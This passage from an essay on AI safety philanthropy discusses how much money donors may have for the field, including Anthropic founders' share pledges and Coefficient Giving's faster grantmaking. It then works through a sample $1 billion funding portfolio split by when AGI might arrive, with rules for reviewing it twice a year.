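The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is especially uncertain. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation has promised at least $1 billion over a year, but this money also has to cover medical research, jobs and other programmes. OpenAI says the money for model safety will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

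Donors rarely publish how much they have set aside, so nobody can say exactly what share of the available money $1.8 billion would be. It would be 45% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer thought donors had earmarked for AI safety in 2022, but 9% if donors have now earmarked $20 billion.

Coefficient Giving says it is speeding up its grantmaking. It approved one $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation, and gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, to a new research organisation called Resolution. It is moving faster partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and partly because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. Since those organisations need time to hire and plan, it argues that money today is worth more than money in two years.

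The amount of new money could be very large. The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion when the company went public. Only part of this will go to AI safety, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient Giving's chief executive Alexander Berger said in July that "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". This is the game that Trammell described. If other donors will soon fund most good projects, a dollar saved for 2028 will do less good than one spent before their money arrives.

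Coefficient Giving says that the main limit on how fast it can expand is staff time, no longer money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that they closed an open call for proposals so that they could spend more time finding people to start organisations the field lacks. A funder who triples her budget without hiring anyone to judge proposals will probably make worse grants.

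Safety donors could also lose much of the new wealth at the same time, because many of them hold much of their wealth in the leading AI companies. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely these companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. A crash would probably mean that AGI was further away, so the field would need money less urgently, but it would have to last longer with far less.

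### A portfolio for one funder

A funder who has $1 billion for AI safety at the start of 2027 and accepts Ord's forecast could divide the money by arrival period. The sums below are judgements, not outputs of the models.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Set aside | Spending | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2031 | 20% | $360 million | $120 million a year for 3 years | Testing current models, checking research done by AI, protecting models from theft |
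| 2032–2038 | 30% | $320 million | $40 million a year for 8 years | Training supervisors, new institutes, laws and treaties |
| After 2038, or never | 50% | $170 million | $10 million a year | Students, research on designs other than language models |
| At any time | – | $150 million | Nothing until a trigger | Urgent projects, AI labor |

The donor spends more on early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because Cotton-Barratt's direct model supports prioritising it and because, if the technology does arrive early, money spent after 2029 would probably come too late to help. She spends less on the latest period because she and other donors will have many more years to fund it.

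She spends $170 million in the first year, or 17% of the fund. That is well above Dickens's 5% and the 8% from Cook's later run. For medium difficulty, Cook and Corlouer found 12% with a median of 2040 and 30% with a median of 2030, so her rate falls between the two. If she trusts the 8% figure more, she can cut the early-arrival spending from $120 million to $30 million a year and keep the rest of the plan. If the unspent money earns 5% a year above inflation, the original plan leaves her with about $595 million at the end of 2029.

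A funder's reserve is for opportunities that don't exist yet. In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, MacAskill and Taylor discuss one such opportunity, paying for AI labor while AI is rapidly improving itself. Unlike human researchers, AI workers might be able to use large sums at short notice. The funder should keep the reserve out of AI companies' shares so that it doesn't lose value too if those shares crash.

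She reviews the plan every 1 June and 1 December, following rules she writes down now. If her estimate of the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 has moved by less than ten percentage points, she changes nothing, because Cook found that small shifts hardly affect the best schedule. If it has risen from 20% to 35%, she moves $100 million from the latest period to the earliest. If it has fallen to 10%, she makes no new grants for early arrival and moves half of the unspent money for early arrival to 2032–2038.

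At each review she also checks what other funders are paying for. By the first review, in June 2027, many of Anthropic's employees should be free to give away their shares. If new donors are already funding the tests and security work on her list, she can spend more on training and institutions.

By the review of December 2029 she will have spent the money for early arrival. If AGI hasn't come by then, the chance that it arrives within the following five years will be between 25% and 29% on Ord's curve, up from 20% today. Unless her forecast has changed for some other reason, she should set aside more money for those five years, and take it from the sum she was keeping for the period after 2038.
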